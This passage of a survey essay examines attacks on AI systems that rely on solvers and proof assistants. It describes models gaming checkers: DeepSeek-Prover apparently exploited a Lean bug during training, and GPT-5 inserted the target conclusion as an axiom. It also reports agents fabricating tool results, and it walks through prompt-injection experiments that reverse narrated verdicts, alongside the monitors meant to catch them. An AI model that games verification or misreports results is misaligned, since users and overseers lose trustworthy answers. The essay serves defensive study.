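| *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* | Newer frontier models | 0 of 40 |
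| *When Coding Agents Get Arms* | GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models, indirect injection only | 81.82% to 90.91% |

### Why the rates differ so much

Success rates vary partly because models differ in how well they resist attacks, but much of the variation comes from what each test counts. The competition's rates cover all 272,000 attempts, including failed experiments, while Kuang and colleagues counted only attacks that had already worked somewhere.

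Old attacks also work less well on newer models. According to the paper on the browser tests, the highest published rates cluster on older models such as GPT-4o, and newer models resisted all 40 of the attacks it reproduced. But those were handwritten versions of the published techniques, and zero successes in 40 attempts is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. In the robot tests, by contrast, GPT-6-generation models never refused, although the percentages suggest a very small sample (81.82% is 9 out of 11). GPT-6 Astra's overall attack success rate rose from 72.22% at low reasoning effort to 94.29% at high effort.

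A low rate can also mean that the agent never opened the file containing the attack. If an attack works only when the agent engages with the planted text, then

attack success rate = P(agent engages with the text) × P(attack works, given that it does)

If an agent opens the file half the time and then obeys its instructions in 40% of those cases, the attack success rate is 20%. The rate is the same for an agent that always opens the file and obeys 20% of the time, although that agent is better at resisting. *SkillHarm* (2026) separately reports how often agents obey after opening the file, which most of the other tests don't.

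*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews 13 collections of malicious-code requests, including RedCode, and concludes that their refusal rates are not comparable. The collections range from 100 to 12,662 prompts, define malicious code differently and use different methods to decide whether a model refused. None reports a standard measure of how well its judges agreed on refusals. Checking the machine's state, as Guo and colleagues and Ba and colleagues did, avoids much of the disagreement over whether an action happened, but someone still has to decide whether that action should count as an attack.

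## Proof assistants as targets

The validity of a mathematical proof does not depend on who asked for it, though whether running a program counts as an attack can. A language model can therefore submit any number of proofs to a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), and the software rejects the invalid ones. However, a Lean proof is also a program that runs on the computer of whoever checks it. In 2025 and 2026, people and models also found several ways to make proof assistants accept, or appear to accept, proofs of false statements.

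### How Lean checks a proof

Lean begins with elaboration, which turns the source text into a term, a formal expression with every step spelled out. A small core program called the kernel then checks the term. Lean's logic treats a statement P as a type and a proof t as a term of that type, so the kernel has to confirm that

t : P

which means that t has type P.

Suppose a model has to prove that a + b = b + a for all natural numbers. It may write a single line that calls a tactic, a program that looks for a proof. During elaboration, the tactic searches the library, finds the theorem that addition is commutative and builds a term that applies it to a and b. The kernel checks this term but not the search that produced it. If a bug makes the tactic build an invalid term, the kernel rejects it.

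The kernel examines a finished object, whereas PALChain's validator had to predict what a program would do. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, describe the difference in terms of logic. A single valid proof p is enough to show that a sentence σ has a proof, but the claim that a program P is safe covers every possible input w:

∃p Prf(p, σ)  compared with  ∀w ¬Viol(P, w)

Here Prf means "is a proof of", and Viol means that the input makes the program do something it must never do. Passing a finite number of tests does not prove the statement on the right. The kernel is also a program, so the claim that it never accepts a false theorem has the same form.

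Elaboration has no comparable protection. Users can write their own tactics, and Lean's reference manual warns that such code can perform arbitrary actions. Building a library written by a determined attacker can compromise the whole computer. Anyone who checks a stranger's proof in the usual way therefore runs the stranger's program, much like the BSI's calculator.

A hostile proof can act on the host machine, for example by reading files, which is a failure of authorization. It can also get Lean to accept a false statement, which is a failure of soundness. Researchers usually demonstrate unsoundness with a proof of `False`, a statement that by definition has no proof. A proof of `False` can be turned into a proof of any statement.

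A tactic can delete files even if the kernel is perfect. A sandbox protects the files, but it doesn't stop a faulty kernel from accepting a false theorem. The two harms can be connected, because code that runs in the same process as the kernel may be able to tamper with the check.

### A theorem that never reached the kernel

In the best-known case of 2025, which involved no attacker, Lean 4.9.0 gave no error or warning for three wrong proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs. Zhu (2025) reported this on May 2 in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*. The proofs used a library-search command that leaves a placeholder where a step is missing. Lean normally warns about placeholders, but another error in these proofs stopped elaboration early, and a bug in Lean's front end suppressed both the warning and the error message. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*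 (2026) explains that Lean silently dropped the theorem before it reached the kernel.

Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, replied within five hours that this was a bad user-interface bug but not a soundness bug. The kernel had not accepted anything false, and no later proof could use the missing theorem. The original form of the bug had already disappeared in version 4.13.0. Zhu found a related form in the current version and reported it on May 3. Morrison announced a fix two days later.

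In *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, Rute (2025) reviewed the checks that DeepSeek could have used. Building the file would not have revealed the problem. Neither would lean4checker, a tool that rechecks compiled proofs, because the theorem wasn't in the compiled file. Using Lean to list the axioms the theorem depended on would have worked, since the command would have returned an error that no such theorem existed. An autograder Rob Lewis wrote for students, which compares a submission with the instructor's file, also caught the problem. Rute expected DeepSeek's score on MiniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, to fall by less than a percentage point.

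How the model came to write such proofs matters more than their small effect on the score. Reinforcement learning rewards the model whenever the checker accepts a proof. In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, GasStationManager (2025), a pseudonymous developer of proof-checking tools, points out that training therefore encourages a model to exploit any flaw it comes across, and that nobody is notified when it does. *LeanTree* (2025) offers some circumstantial evidence. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model had beaten its 671-billion-parameter one on some problems about cardinal numbers, and *LeanTree* suggests that only the smaller model had learned to exploit the search command.

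GasStationManager proposed adding statements known to be false, called "canaries", to the training set, so that an accepted proof of one would expose a broken checker. Rute replied that a model might not try to prove something blatantly false. GasStationManager acknowledged that discarding models caught this way could favor models that avoid the canaries and exploit the flaw elsewhere. Rute was more hopeful about better checkers, and thought that with good standards such problems would become rare unless somebody found "a true bug in the actual kernel".

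### Checks for hostile proofs

Lean's manual separates honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious category. That is a sensible default after the DeepSeek case, where nobody intended to cheat. The manual lists four checks of increasing strength:

| Check | What it adds | What the user still has to trust |
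|---|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | The kernel has accepted a proof of the theorem | The authors of imported libraries, and any axioms they declared |
| List of axioms | Reveals gaps and extra assumptions, including those in earlier theorems | The authors of imported libraries |
| lean4checker | Replays the compiled proofs through the kernel, which catches theorems that skipped it | The format of the compiled files, and that no library has attacked the computer or changed what the statement means |
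| Comparator | Builds the proof in a sandbox and compares the result with a trusted copy of the statement | The kernel, the sandbox, Comparator itself and the trusted statement |

Lean can list the axioms that a proof depends on. Most proofs depend on at most three standard axioms, so any other axiom in the list is worth checking. A placeholder for a missing step also appears in the list as an axiom.

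Developers at the Lean FRO, the organization behind Lean, built Comparator for a series of AI mathematics competitions. The documentation in Reservoir's *Comparator* warns users not to compile the submitted proof before running Comparator, because code in the proof could change the trusted statement, and Comparator would then check the wrong theorem.

SafeVerify, an older tool from GasStationManager, does much the same job. It replays a proof through a fresh kernel, as lean4checker does, and also checks that the expected theorem is present with the same name and type and uses no axioms beyond the standard three. According to Reservoir, it doesn't check for keywords that make Lean substitute different code when a definition runs. That gap matters mainly to people who want to run a verified program, because someone who only wants a theorem can reject proofs that rely on running compiled code.

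### Three containers for one proof

OEIS Open, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, shows how these checks work together. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS OPEN*, gave language models 492 open conjectures about integer sequences, which other researchers had written in Lean. A model could succeed by proving either the conjecture or its negation. Because it had a command line and its own copy of Lean, it could also try to tamper with the checking. Adamczewski therefore split each attempt across three containers, none of which had network access:

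1. The model works in the first container, and only the source text of its proof leaves it. Changing the local copy of Lean or its library achieves nothing.
2. A second container, with a clean copy of Lean, compiles the proof. Any code hidden in the proof runs here, away from the final verdict.
3. A third container receives the compiled file and runs SafeVerify on it, using Adamczewski's own copy of the conjecture.

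If a model redefines a term in the conjecture to make it trivially true, SafeVerify compares the definitions with the originals and rejects the submission. If the model declares the conjecture as a new axiom, SafeVerify rejects it because the axiom isn't on the permitted list. If the model inserts a theorem without sending it to the kernel, SafeVerify sends it to the kernel during replay.

Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of the 492 conjectures. Adamczewski then rechecked its submissions with Comparator, which confirmed all except those for five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect. Comparator also accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because SafeVerify ran out of resources, which brought the total to 144. The two tools have different authors and agreed on almost all the submissions, and neither kind of disagreement involved a model cheating.

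*Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (Szeider, 2026) calls a component of such a pipeline trusted if a fault in it can lead to a false theorem, and adversarial if a fault can at most make the check fail. By this definition, the model and its whole container are adversarial. Adamczewski lists the kernel, SafeVerify and the isolation between containers as the parts that remain trusted. The Lean statement also has to match the conjecture, because a valid proof of a different statement may not settle it.

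The compiled file is a possible weak point in this design. SafeVerify is adapted from lean4checker, which, according to Lean's manual, reads compiled files without validating their format. Comparator exports the proof in a sandbox and validates the exported text before using it, to avoid loading compiled files into the checking process. Adamczewski plans to use Comparator in future versions of the benchmark.

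### Bugs in the kernel

SafeVerify and Comparator both call Lean's kernel, so neither can protect users from a bug in it. For years, such a bug seemed unlikely. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that nobody found a soundness bug in the kernel during the release history of Lean 3. Lean's designers had kept the kernel simple partly because Coq's more complicated one occasionally had such bugs.

In March 2026, Stérin, a researcher working with Claude Opus 4.6, found seven proofs of `False` in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. The result matched the two systems' reputations, but failing to find a flaw is weak evidence that a kernel is sound. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026), a security advisory, lists every version of Lean 4 up to 4.31.0 as affected by a flaw that surfaced in July. If the advisory is right, Lean already had this flaw when Stérin searched it.

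Lean's developers repaired its kernel twice within a week in July. Version 4.32.1, released on July 22, fixed a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could exploit it only by running code in the same process as the kernel. According to Lean's notes for version 4.32.1 (2026), such code could already get a bad proof accepted in "other, blunter, ways". Comparator was unaffected because it keeps hostile code out of the kernel's process.

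The bug fixed in 4.32.2 was more serious. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd numbers and adding one, always leads to 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, with no gaps and no suspicious axioms, because it failed to check part of an unusual kind of declaration. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the problem to a short proof of `False` and reported it. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later. Lean's notes for version 4.32.2 (2026), dated the same day, confirm that an attacker could exploit the bug even when the user ran Comparator. (Brossard's advisory of August 2 told readers that no stable release contained the fix, which conflicts with this date.)

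Brossard rated the flaw 7.1 out of 10 for severity, compared with 9.8 for PALChain's. He counted a total loss of integrity, since an attacker could prove anything, but no exposure of confidential data and no loss of service. He was most concerned about people who use Lean to verify software, because a malicious package could make a false safety proof look valid. He also noted that the Lean project had no private channel for reporting vulnerabilities. VulnCheck published a catalog entry, *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026), on August 20.

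### Can a second kernel help?

Kumar's disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent Lean kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. According to the Lean developers' postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length on the discussion site Tildes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, nanoda did perform the check that the official kernel had missed. It accepted the disproof because of an unrelated bug, which Jeremy Chen had reported and which nanoda's current version no longer contained. The episode is therefore less damaging to the idea of checking a proof twice than it first appeared.

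Let F₁ be the set of invalid proofs that the official kernel accepts, and F₂ the set that nanoda accepts. An attacker who faces both kernels needs a proof in

F₁ ∩ F₂

Two unrelated bugs would rarely affect the same proof by chance, but an attacker can write a proof that exploits both, as Kumar's did. The postmortem still concludes that a second kernel works, since getting the proof past both required two separate bugs, but users need current versions of both. A second kernel helps less when it copies the first one's logic. The postmortem reports that lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean, had the same bug as the official one because its authors had ported the relevant part.

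It is unclear how the AI model came to combine the two bugs. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the official fix, suggested that models had recently become good enough to find bugs like these.

Lean's notes for version 4.33.0 (2026), released on August 10, list twelve kernel-related changes. Five of them fix definite soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of these five bugs affected Comparator users who didn't also run an external checker. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's internal models to find three more ways to prove `False`. Lean's notes for version 4.33.1 (2026) show that the fixes for these first shipped on August 21, although Lean's notes for version 4.34.0 (2026), dated September 14, present them as the focus of that later release.

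| Flaw | Reported by | First stable release with the fix | What happened with nanoda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing check on a declaration | Gopinathan, from Kumar's proof | 4.32.2 | A week-old version accepted the proof because of its own bug |
| Stored comparisons whose results depended on the order of earlier queries | Selsam | 4.33.1 | It rejected both known exploits |
| Missing check on whether a term is a proposition | Selsam | 4.33.1 | It accepted the false proof |
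| Overflowing counter in Lean's runtime (the code that supports running programs) | Selsam | 4.33.1 | It was unaffected, because it doesn't use that runtime |

Nanoda would have stopped two of these four attacks, and a third if the user had updated it. The fourth got past both kernels, although Lean's developers believe that lean4lean would have caught it. This is a good argument for running several independently written kernels.

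All three of Selsam's exploits required deliberately constructed input that ordinary source code doesn't contain. They matter to someone checking untrusted proofs, such as the operator of a prize competition, but they are no reason to doubt published proofs, including the Lean formalizations that came with many of the more than 700 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026.

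### A disagreement between logic and compiled code

Some Lean proofs use native evaluation, in which the kernel accepts the result of a compiled program without checking it. This is useful because compiled code runs far faster than the kernel's step-by-step calculation, but a bug in the compiler or in a hand-optimized library function can make a false statement provable.

In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published such a case in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. Its researchers were using GPT-5.6 to test a code review method when they found a low-level text function whose compiled version disagreed with its logical definition. They used the contradiction to produce a very short "proof" of the theorem, which had taken mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. Lean's editor showed its check marks, but the list of axioms contained an extra entry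 for native evaluation. Adamczewski's pipeline would have rejected the proof for that entry alone.

A Lean contributor proposed a fix for the memory-safety part of the problem about 90 minutes after the report, and the developers merged it roughly 90 minutes later. Another contributor removed the remaining disagreement within five days. Version 4.34.0 includes the fixes.

Banning native evaluation altogether would rule out some useful work. Szeider used it to bring the solution of the empty-hexagon problem in geometry into Lean as a theorem. The solver's certificates came to 174 terabytes, and Lean checked them as they arrived without storing them. He proved that a corrupted or hostile certificate can only make the check fail, so the solver is adversarial in his sense. This approach also requires trusting Lean's compiler and runtime. According to Lean's manual, fixed, well-reviewed uses of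 native evaluation are generally trustworthy, but unrestricted use can create invalid proofs. External checkers can't verify proofs that use native evaluation, because they lack access to the compiler.

### Stronger kernels or an unsuitable foundation?

The events of 2026 can be read as evidence that AI models are making proof assistants safer. The bugs existed before the models found them, and most of the people involved reported what they found. Each repair also led to further work. Lean's developers added checks that reject malformed declarations even where no exploit is known, and promised to invest in more independent kernels. In a June presentation, Lean (2026) had already described a public site where anybody can submit a kernel, on the principle that disagreements between kernels expose bugs neither would catch alone. One entrant, described in Lean's *Checker "kiota"*, rechecks Mathlib,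 Lean's main mathematics library, in about 37 minutes, which is fast enough to make a second check practical for any important result.

Proof assistants were arguably built for honest users. Lean's extensibility lets mathematicians write their own tactics, but it also lets a proof run arbitrary code, and the "blunter" attacks in the notes for 4.32.1 come from that design. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, said of the July bug that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels" and expected more cases. A hostile user can run the same searches as Hulin or Selsam and keep the results secret. Even a fix released within an hour doesn't help anyone who checks proofs with an older version.

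I think the first view is right about kernels and the second is right about the software around them. A kernel is small enough that repeated searches for flaws and independent rewrites can meaningfully improve it, though failed attacks can never prove it sound. Elaboration can't improve in the same way while it has to run whatever tactics a proof contains, so it needs a sandbox no matter how good the kernel becomes.

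A different architecture would not remove the problem. In *Why not just use Lean?*, Paulson (2026) defends LCF, an older approach that the proof assistant Isabelle follows. In LCF, the programming language ensures that only the kernel's inference rules can create a theorem, so the system doesn't need to keep a large proof term. This makes the system simpler, but by default it leaves no complete proof for a second kernel to replay. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post about the Collatz case on his blog, Machine Logic, Paulson writes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, and that another could turn up tomorrow.

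## When the solver is right and the answer is wrong

A hijacked model can make a solver-backed answer wrong without running any harmful code. It can change the question when writing the formula (formalization) or misreport the verdict when explaining it to the user (narration). In both cases the solver works correctly and its certificate is valid. Neither attack needs a bug like those in Lean's kernel, which made the verdict itself false.

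Suppose a company has a rule that managers approve the expenses of everyone in their own department. An auditor asks an assistant whether the rule stops people from approving their own expenses. The model should ask the solver for a case that breaks this property. If a is the approver and s is the person who submitted the expense, the formula is

Manager(a) ∧ Department(a) = Department(s) ∧ a = s

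This is satisfiable because any manager who submits an expense satisfies it, so the rule has a loophole. Suppose someone who benefits from the loophole has planted text in the policy document that makes the model add the condition a ≠ s, which no company rule contains. The formula now contradicts itself, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" with a valid certificate, and the auditor wrongly concludes that nobody can approve their own expenses. A sandbox would not block this, because the model has only written a few constraints.

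### What makes a formula faithful

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) distinguishes valid proofs, which Lean's kernel accepts, from faithful formalizations, which preserve the meaning of the original sentences. Either can exist without the other. The auditor received what *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, calls a "confidently wrong certificate".

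Researchers define faithfulness in several ways. Write φ* for the formula the user intended and D(φ) for the correct verdict on φ. Huang and Deng count a formalization as faithful if

D(φ) = D(φ*)

This is a lenient test, because a badly wrong formula passes if it happens to get the same verdict. Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, require the formula to be logically equivalent to some admissible reading of the sentence. If M(N) is the set of readings of a sentence N, the condition is

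∃I ∈ M(N): φ ≡ I

They allow for several readings because ordinary sentences are ambiguous. "Every student read a book" can mean that each student read some book or other, or that they all read the same one. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) instead uses a probability distribution over readings, and requires the formula to be provably equivalent to a randomly drawn reading with probability at least 1 − ε.

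The choice of definition matters more when someone is attacking the system. Under Clark and Katz's condition, a hijacked model could pick whichever admissible reading suits the attacker, and the formula would still count as faithful. With a small ε, the probabilistic definition would reject a reading that few people intend.

### How often models translate faithfully

In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues asked models to translate 227 university-level mathematical statements into Lean, without proving them. The researchers accepted a translation if it compiled and two language models each graded its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10. On a random sample, this rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers in 54 of 59 cases.

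An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% passed the faithfulness test. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the difference, 23.8 of 29.5 percentage points, was real errors. In one case, the textbook stated that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The agent wrote those conditions in Lean almost word for word. But Lean's library Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition without containing the identity. One of the two grading models and one of the human reviewers gave this translation full marks.

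Compiler feedback helped the agent but also hid some of its errors. Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 statements that compiled, of which 45 passed the faithfulness test. When it could read Lean's error messages and try again, 203 compiled and 127 passed. The number that compiled but failed the test rose from 9 to 76. Lean returns an error when it can't process a statement, and the model can get rid of the error by writing a different statement.

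The newest models in the study do far better. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced translations that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements, and GPT-5.2, the only judge, accepted 83.3% from each. A further review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol classified only 4 of the 54 rejections as translation errors and attributed most of the others to mistakes by the judge. Claude Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. Nobody rechecked the translations that the judge accepted. Still, the error rate on textbook mathematics is probably now only a few percent.

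Contracts are harder. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, had five models translate clauses from real non-disclosure agreements into logic, so that the solver Z3 could decide whether a clause entails a given claim, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy ranged from 42.1% for Llama 3.1 8B to 74.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Always answering "neither" would have scored 48%. Some failures were programs that never ran, but the models also added legal obligations that were not in the clause. The hijacked model changed the expense rule in the same way, so a reviewer who finds an extra condition can't tell from the formula whether it is a mistake or an attack. The answer key is also less certain than in mathematics, since the two annotators disagreed on 19% of the examples.

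To test whether models cheat, Kim and colleagues gave 303 logic problems to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. In some runs, they told the models which answer to prove and hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. When a model wrote the formulas and the proof together, it usually reported failure instead of distorting the translation. When the researchers fixed the formulas first and asked for the proof in a second stage, GPT-5 added axioms in 107 cases, most often the conclusion it was supposed to prove. Software can catch this by comparing the two stages. DeepSeek-R1's errors were mostly in the first stage, which has no earlier version to compare against.

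One of DeepSeek-R1's mistranslations shows how hard these errors can be to spot. The question was about "a design by Max", but the model wrote a formula about a design that Max adores. Its reasoning mentioned the substitution, yet the language model that checked the translations for errors missed it. A hijacked model could make the same kind of change deliberately, and the rest of the proof would be consistent with it.

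### Misleading names

An outsider may also be able to spoil a formalization without giving the model any instructions. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) changed only the names in planning problems, such as the names of actions and objects. In one problem, Unlock, an agent must open a locked door with a key. The rules stay the same whatever the key is called. A symbolic planner treats names as arbitrary labels, and Obadinma and Zhu used a symbolic solver to confirm that every renamed problem still had a solution.

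They trained a small language model to invent names that made other models fail. One of the systems they attacked, LLMFP, resembles the solver pipelines described earlier. A model encodes the planning problem as an optimization problem and writes code to solve it, and a formal planner checks the outcome. With DeepSeek-R1 as the model, LLMFP's success rates were:

| Task | Original names | Random English words | Adversarial names |
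|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock | 98% | 93% | 3% |
| Go To Object | 93% | 87% | 20% |
| Blocks World | 72% | 36% | 30% |

Using a solver gave no protection on Unlock, because the model still had to read the names to write the encoding. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 14% of the time when it planned without a solver, compared with 3% for LLMFP with one.

This attack made plans fail, which a user would often notice. It didn't let the attacker choose a false answer, so it is closer to sabotage than to the attack on the expense rule. The models were also fairly old by late 2026. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 to work out the ordinary meaning of the names first, it usually succeeded and then planned well with the translated version. A developer could also have ordinary code replace untrusted names with random words before the model reads them. Judging by the table, this would lower the success rate only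 slightly on the first two tasks but would halve it on Blocks World, where random words did almost as much damage as the attack.

### Checking the formula

A second language model is an unreliable check on a translation. Clark and Katz built 2,000 pairs, each with a long sentence and a formula, and half of the formulas contained a single error. The best of three small models used as judges accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but rejected only 49.9% of the wrong ones.

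Their own method, FOL-Proof, checks formulas without a language model. A hand-built English grammar produces the possible readings of a sentence, ordinary code turns them into logic, and Z3 checks whether any of them is equivalent to the model's formula. FOL-Proof classified all 2,000 pairs correctly. When it was used as a gate in front of a reasoning program, the system gave no wrong answers on three benchmarks, but it answered only 25.5%, 70.2% and 56.7% of the questions, because one uncertified premise blocks the whole problem. A grammar doesn't follow instructions in the text it parses, so this kind of check is attractive against a hijacked model. But the benchmarks use simple, regular English, and each one needed its own conversion rules. FOL-Proof also doesn't support equality, so it couldn't handle the expense rule.

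Mathematicians who solve many problems of the same kind can prove that their encoding is right. Szeider writes the encoding in Lean, together with a proof that an "unsatisfiable" verdict implies the intended theorem, so the proof fails if the encoding is wrong. Somebody still has to read the Lean statement and decide whether it matches what they meant, and few people would do this much work for a single question about expenses.

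Most other systems depend on a person reading the formula. For contracts, Wang and colleagues suggest having the solver find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change its answer, so that a lawyer could accept or reject those assumptions without checking the whole translation.

### From verdict to answer

Even with a faithful formula and a correct verdict, the user may read the wrong answer. Huang and Deng call this the narration gap. With the certificate and its checker included, their chain from question to answer is

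q →(F) φ →(D) (v, c) →(χ) v →(N) a

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| F | The model turns the question q into a formula φ |
| D | The solver returns a verdict v and a certificate c |
| χ | A checker accepts the certificate only if v is the correct verdict for φ |
| N | The model turns v into the answer a |
| ρ | A fixed rule gives the answer that follows from a verdict |
| v̂(a) | The verdict as restated in the answer |
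| ê(a) | The conclusion that the answer gives the user |

In the experiments, the formula describes a violation of a property, so ρ maps "unsatisfiable" to "the property holds" and "satisfiable" to "the property fails". Narration is faithful if ê(a) = ρ(v).

Their example formula is

(x ∨ y) ∧ ¬x ∧ ¬y

The second and third parts require x and y to be false, but the first requires at least one of them to be true, so the formula is unsatisfiable. A checker can confirm this by trying all four combinations of values. If the formula describes a violation, the right conclusion is that the property holds.

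Suppose an attacker has placed a false correction next to the solver's result, and the model reads it before writing the answer. Huang and Deng distinguish two ways the attack can succeed. In a compliant failure, the model reverses both the verdict and the conclusion, telling the user that the formula is satisfiable and the property fails. In a stealthy failure, it correctly reports that the formula is unsatisfiable but still concludes that the property fails. A logician would notice the contradiction, but a user who asked only whether the property holds probably wouldn't. Software that compares the restated verdict with the solver's output wouldn't detect it either.

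### The experiment

Huang and Deng tested five open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. Half of the formulas they used were satisfiable. They kept the formulas to 8 or 10 variables so that they could check every verdict independently of the solver. For an unsatisfiable formula with 10 variables, this meant trying all 1,024 combinations of true and false.

The experiment used four injection templates. Two hid the injected text inside the formula, and two put it in a note beside the result. In each pair, one template was blatant and the other subtle. The attacker couldn't change the developer's instructions, the verdict or the checker. Each of the five models faced 24 formulas with each template, for a total of 480 trials per condition. The second condition used a hardened prompt, which included a warning that the formula and notes were untrusted and that only the verified verdict counted.

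Without an injection, the models almost always reported the right conclusion. Only Llama made mistakes, in 4 of 240 trials. With an injection, the conclusion was reversed in 295 of the 480 trials, or 61%. The hardened prompt cut this to 68 trials, or 14%, but helped some models much more than others:

| Model | Reversed, ordinary prompt | Reversed, hardened prompt |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 91% | 26% |
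| Gemma 3 12B | 81% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 53% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 28% | 1% |

The result for gpt-oss-20B is surprising because the same model resisted pressure from the user. In a separate test, the user claimed to have worked out the opposite answer by hand. Llama contradicted the verified verdict in 62% of those trials, while gpt-oss-20B never did. A developer who tests a model only by arguing with it could therefore misjudge how it handles planted text.

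Huang and Deng also tried two injections written to counter the hardened prompt. The first was meant to persuade the model that the warning did not apply to the planted text. It reversed the conclusion in 43% of trials, recovering much of the success rate the attack had lost to the hardened prompt. The second reversed the conclusion in 22% of trials.

Stealthy failures made up 57% of the reversals with the ordinary prompt and 53% with the hardened one. These percentages imply that hardening reduced both kinds of failure by about three-quarters, with stealthy failures falling from about 168 to 36 and compliant ones from about 127 to 32. They don't support Huang and Deng's conclusion that hardening mostly removes compliant failures and barely affects stealthy ones. The more useful finding is that about half of the remaining failures would still get past a check on the restated verdict.

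They also argue that the models were doing more than following commands, since blatant and subtle templates worked about equally well (64% and 59%). The most successful template, at 71%, was a subtle one that they say contains no imperative. But it includes a polite request, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models followed an instruction or accepted a false claim.

The 61% figure shouldn't be applied to current commercial products. Huang and Deng left out frontier models, partly because they wanted systems they could inspect, and attack rates in other tests vary widely between models. The injections were short synthetic texts in a single exchange, and every question had only two possible answers. A real attacker might aim for a smaller distortion, such as leaving out a condition, which wouldn't count in this experiment.

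Models can also misreport tool results when nobody is attacking them. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) finds that in 10% to 25% of tool failures, depending on the prompt, agents state a value they don't have or invent a reason for withholding it. They report the failure honestly when the tool's response clearly marks it as one. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tests agents on deliberately corrupted tool output and finds that some mention the correct value but still give the corrupted one as their answer. This resembles a stealthy failure, except that the tool was wrong and the model had the correct value.

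### Which monitor catches a reversal

A monitor is software that compares parts of the answer and raises an alarm if they don't fit. Huang and Deng consider three. The verdict monitor checks whether the restated verdict matches the solver's, the consistency monitor checks whether the conclusion follows from the restated verdict, and the conclusion monitor checks whether the conclusion follows from the solver's verdict. For the unsatisfiable example, they behave as follows:

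| Narration | Restated verdict | Conclusion | Verdict monitor | Consistency monitor | Conclusion monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Unsatisfiable | Holds | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Compliant failure | Satisfiable | Fails | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Stealthy failure | Unsatisfiable | Fails | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |

Their first theorem states that the conclusion monitor catches every reversal without false alarms, and that no monitor can do this without both the conclusion and the true verdict. The proof follows the table. The verdict monitor can't distinguish a stealthy failure from a faithful answer, because the restated verdict is correct. The consistency monitor can't distinguish a compliant failure from a faithful answer about a formula with the opposite verdict.

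A developer could run the first two monitors together. If the restated verdict is right and the conclusion follows from it, the conclusion also follows from the true verdict. The pair therefore catches every reversal, but only because together they have all the information that the conclusion monitor uses.

The second theorem is that a perfect monitor exists exactly when a perfect enforcer does, where an enforcer is software that replaces the model's conclusion with ρ(v). Both exist exactly when software can compute the answer from the verdict. A monitor has to compute ρ(v) to check a conclusion, and software that can compute ρ(v) can also output it. Conversely, comparing an enforcer's output with the model's conclusion gives a monitor.

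A developer who can build a perfect monitor doesn't need one, because the same software can give the answer.

### Printing the computed answer

For a yes-or-no question, one branch in ordinary code fixes this. If the checked verdict is "unsatisfiable", the application prints that the property holds; otherwise, it prints that the property fails. An injection into the narration can't reverse this line because the model doesn't write it. SatLM and LINC already work this way, though for other reasons.

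Printing is also easier than monitoring. The models in the experiment had to end with two lines in a fixed format, so software could read their conclusions reliably. If a model answered in ordinary prose, a monitor would first have to work out the model's conclusion, and could get it wrong. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) offers some related evidence from tests without an attacker. When models passed an intermediate result to a tool for the final step, the mismatch between that result and the answer almost disappeared.

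The application may still let a model explain the result. A hijacked model could then argue persuasively that the computed answer is wrong, and the user might believe it. Developers can reduce this risk by displaying the computed answer separately from the model's text, or by leaving out the explanation for important decisions.

Many solver results contain more than a yes or no. For the tour of Austria's provincial capitals, software could print the order of the cities and the total length directly from the solver's output. But if the user asks whether the trip is worth taking, the answer depends on more than the solver's verdict, and no simple rule can compute it. Huang and Deng's theorem offers no perfect defense in such cases. Its worst case assumes an attacker who fully controls the narration, though, and even their undefended models resisted 39% of the injections.

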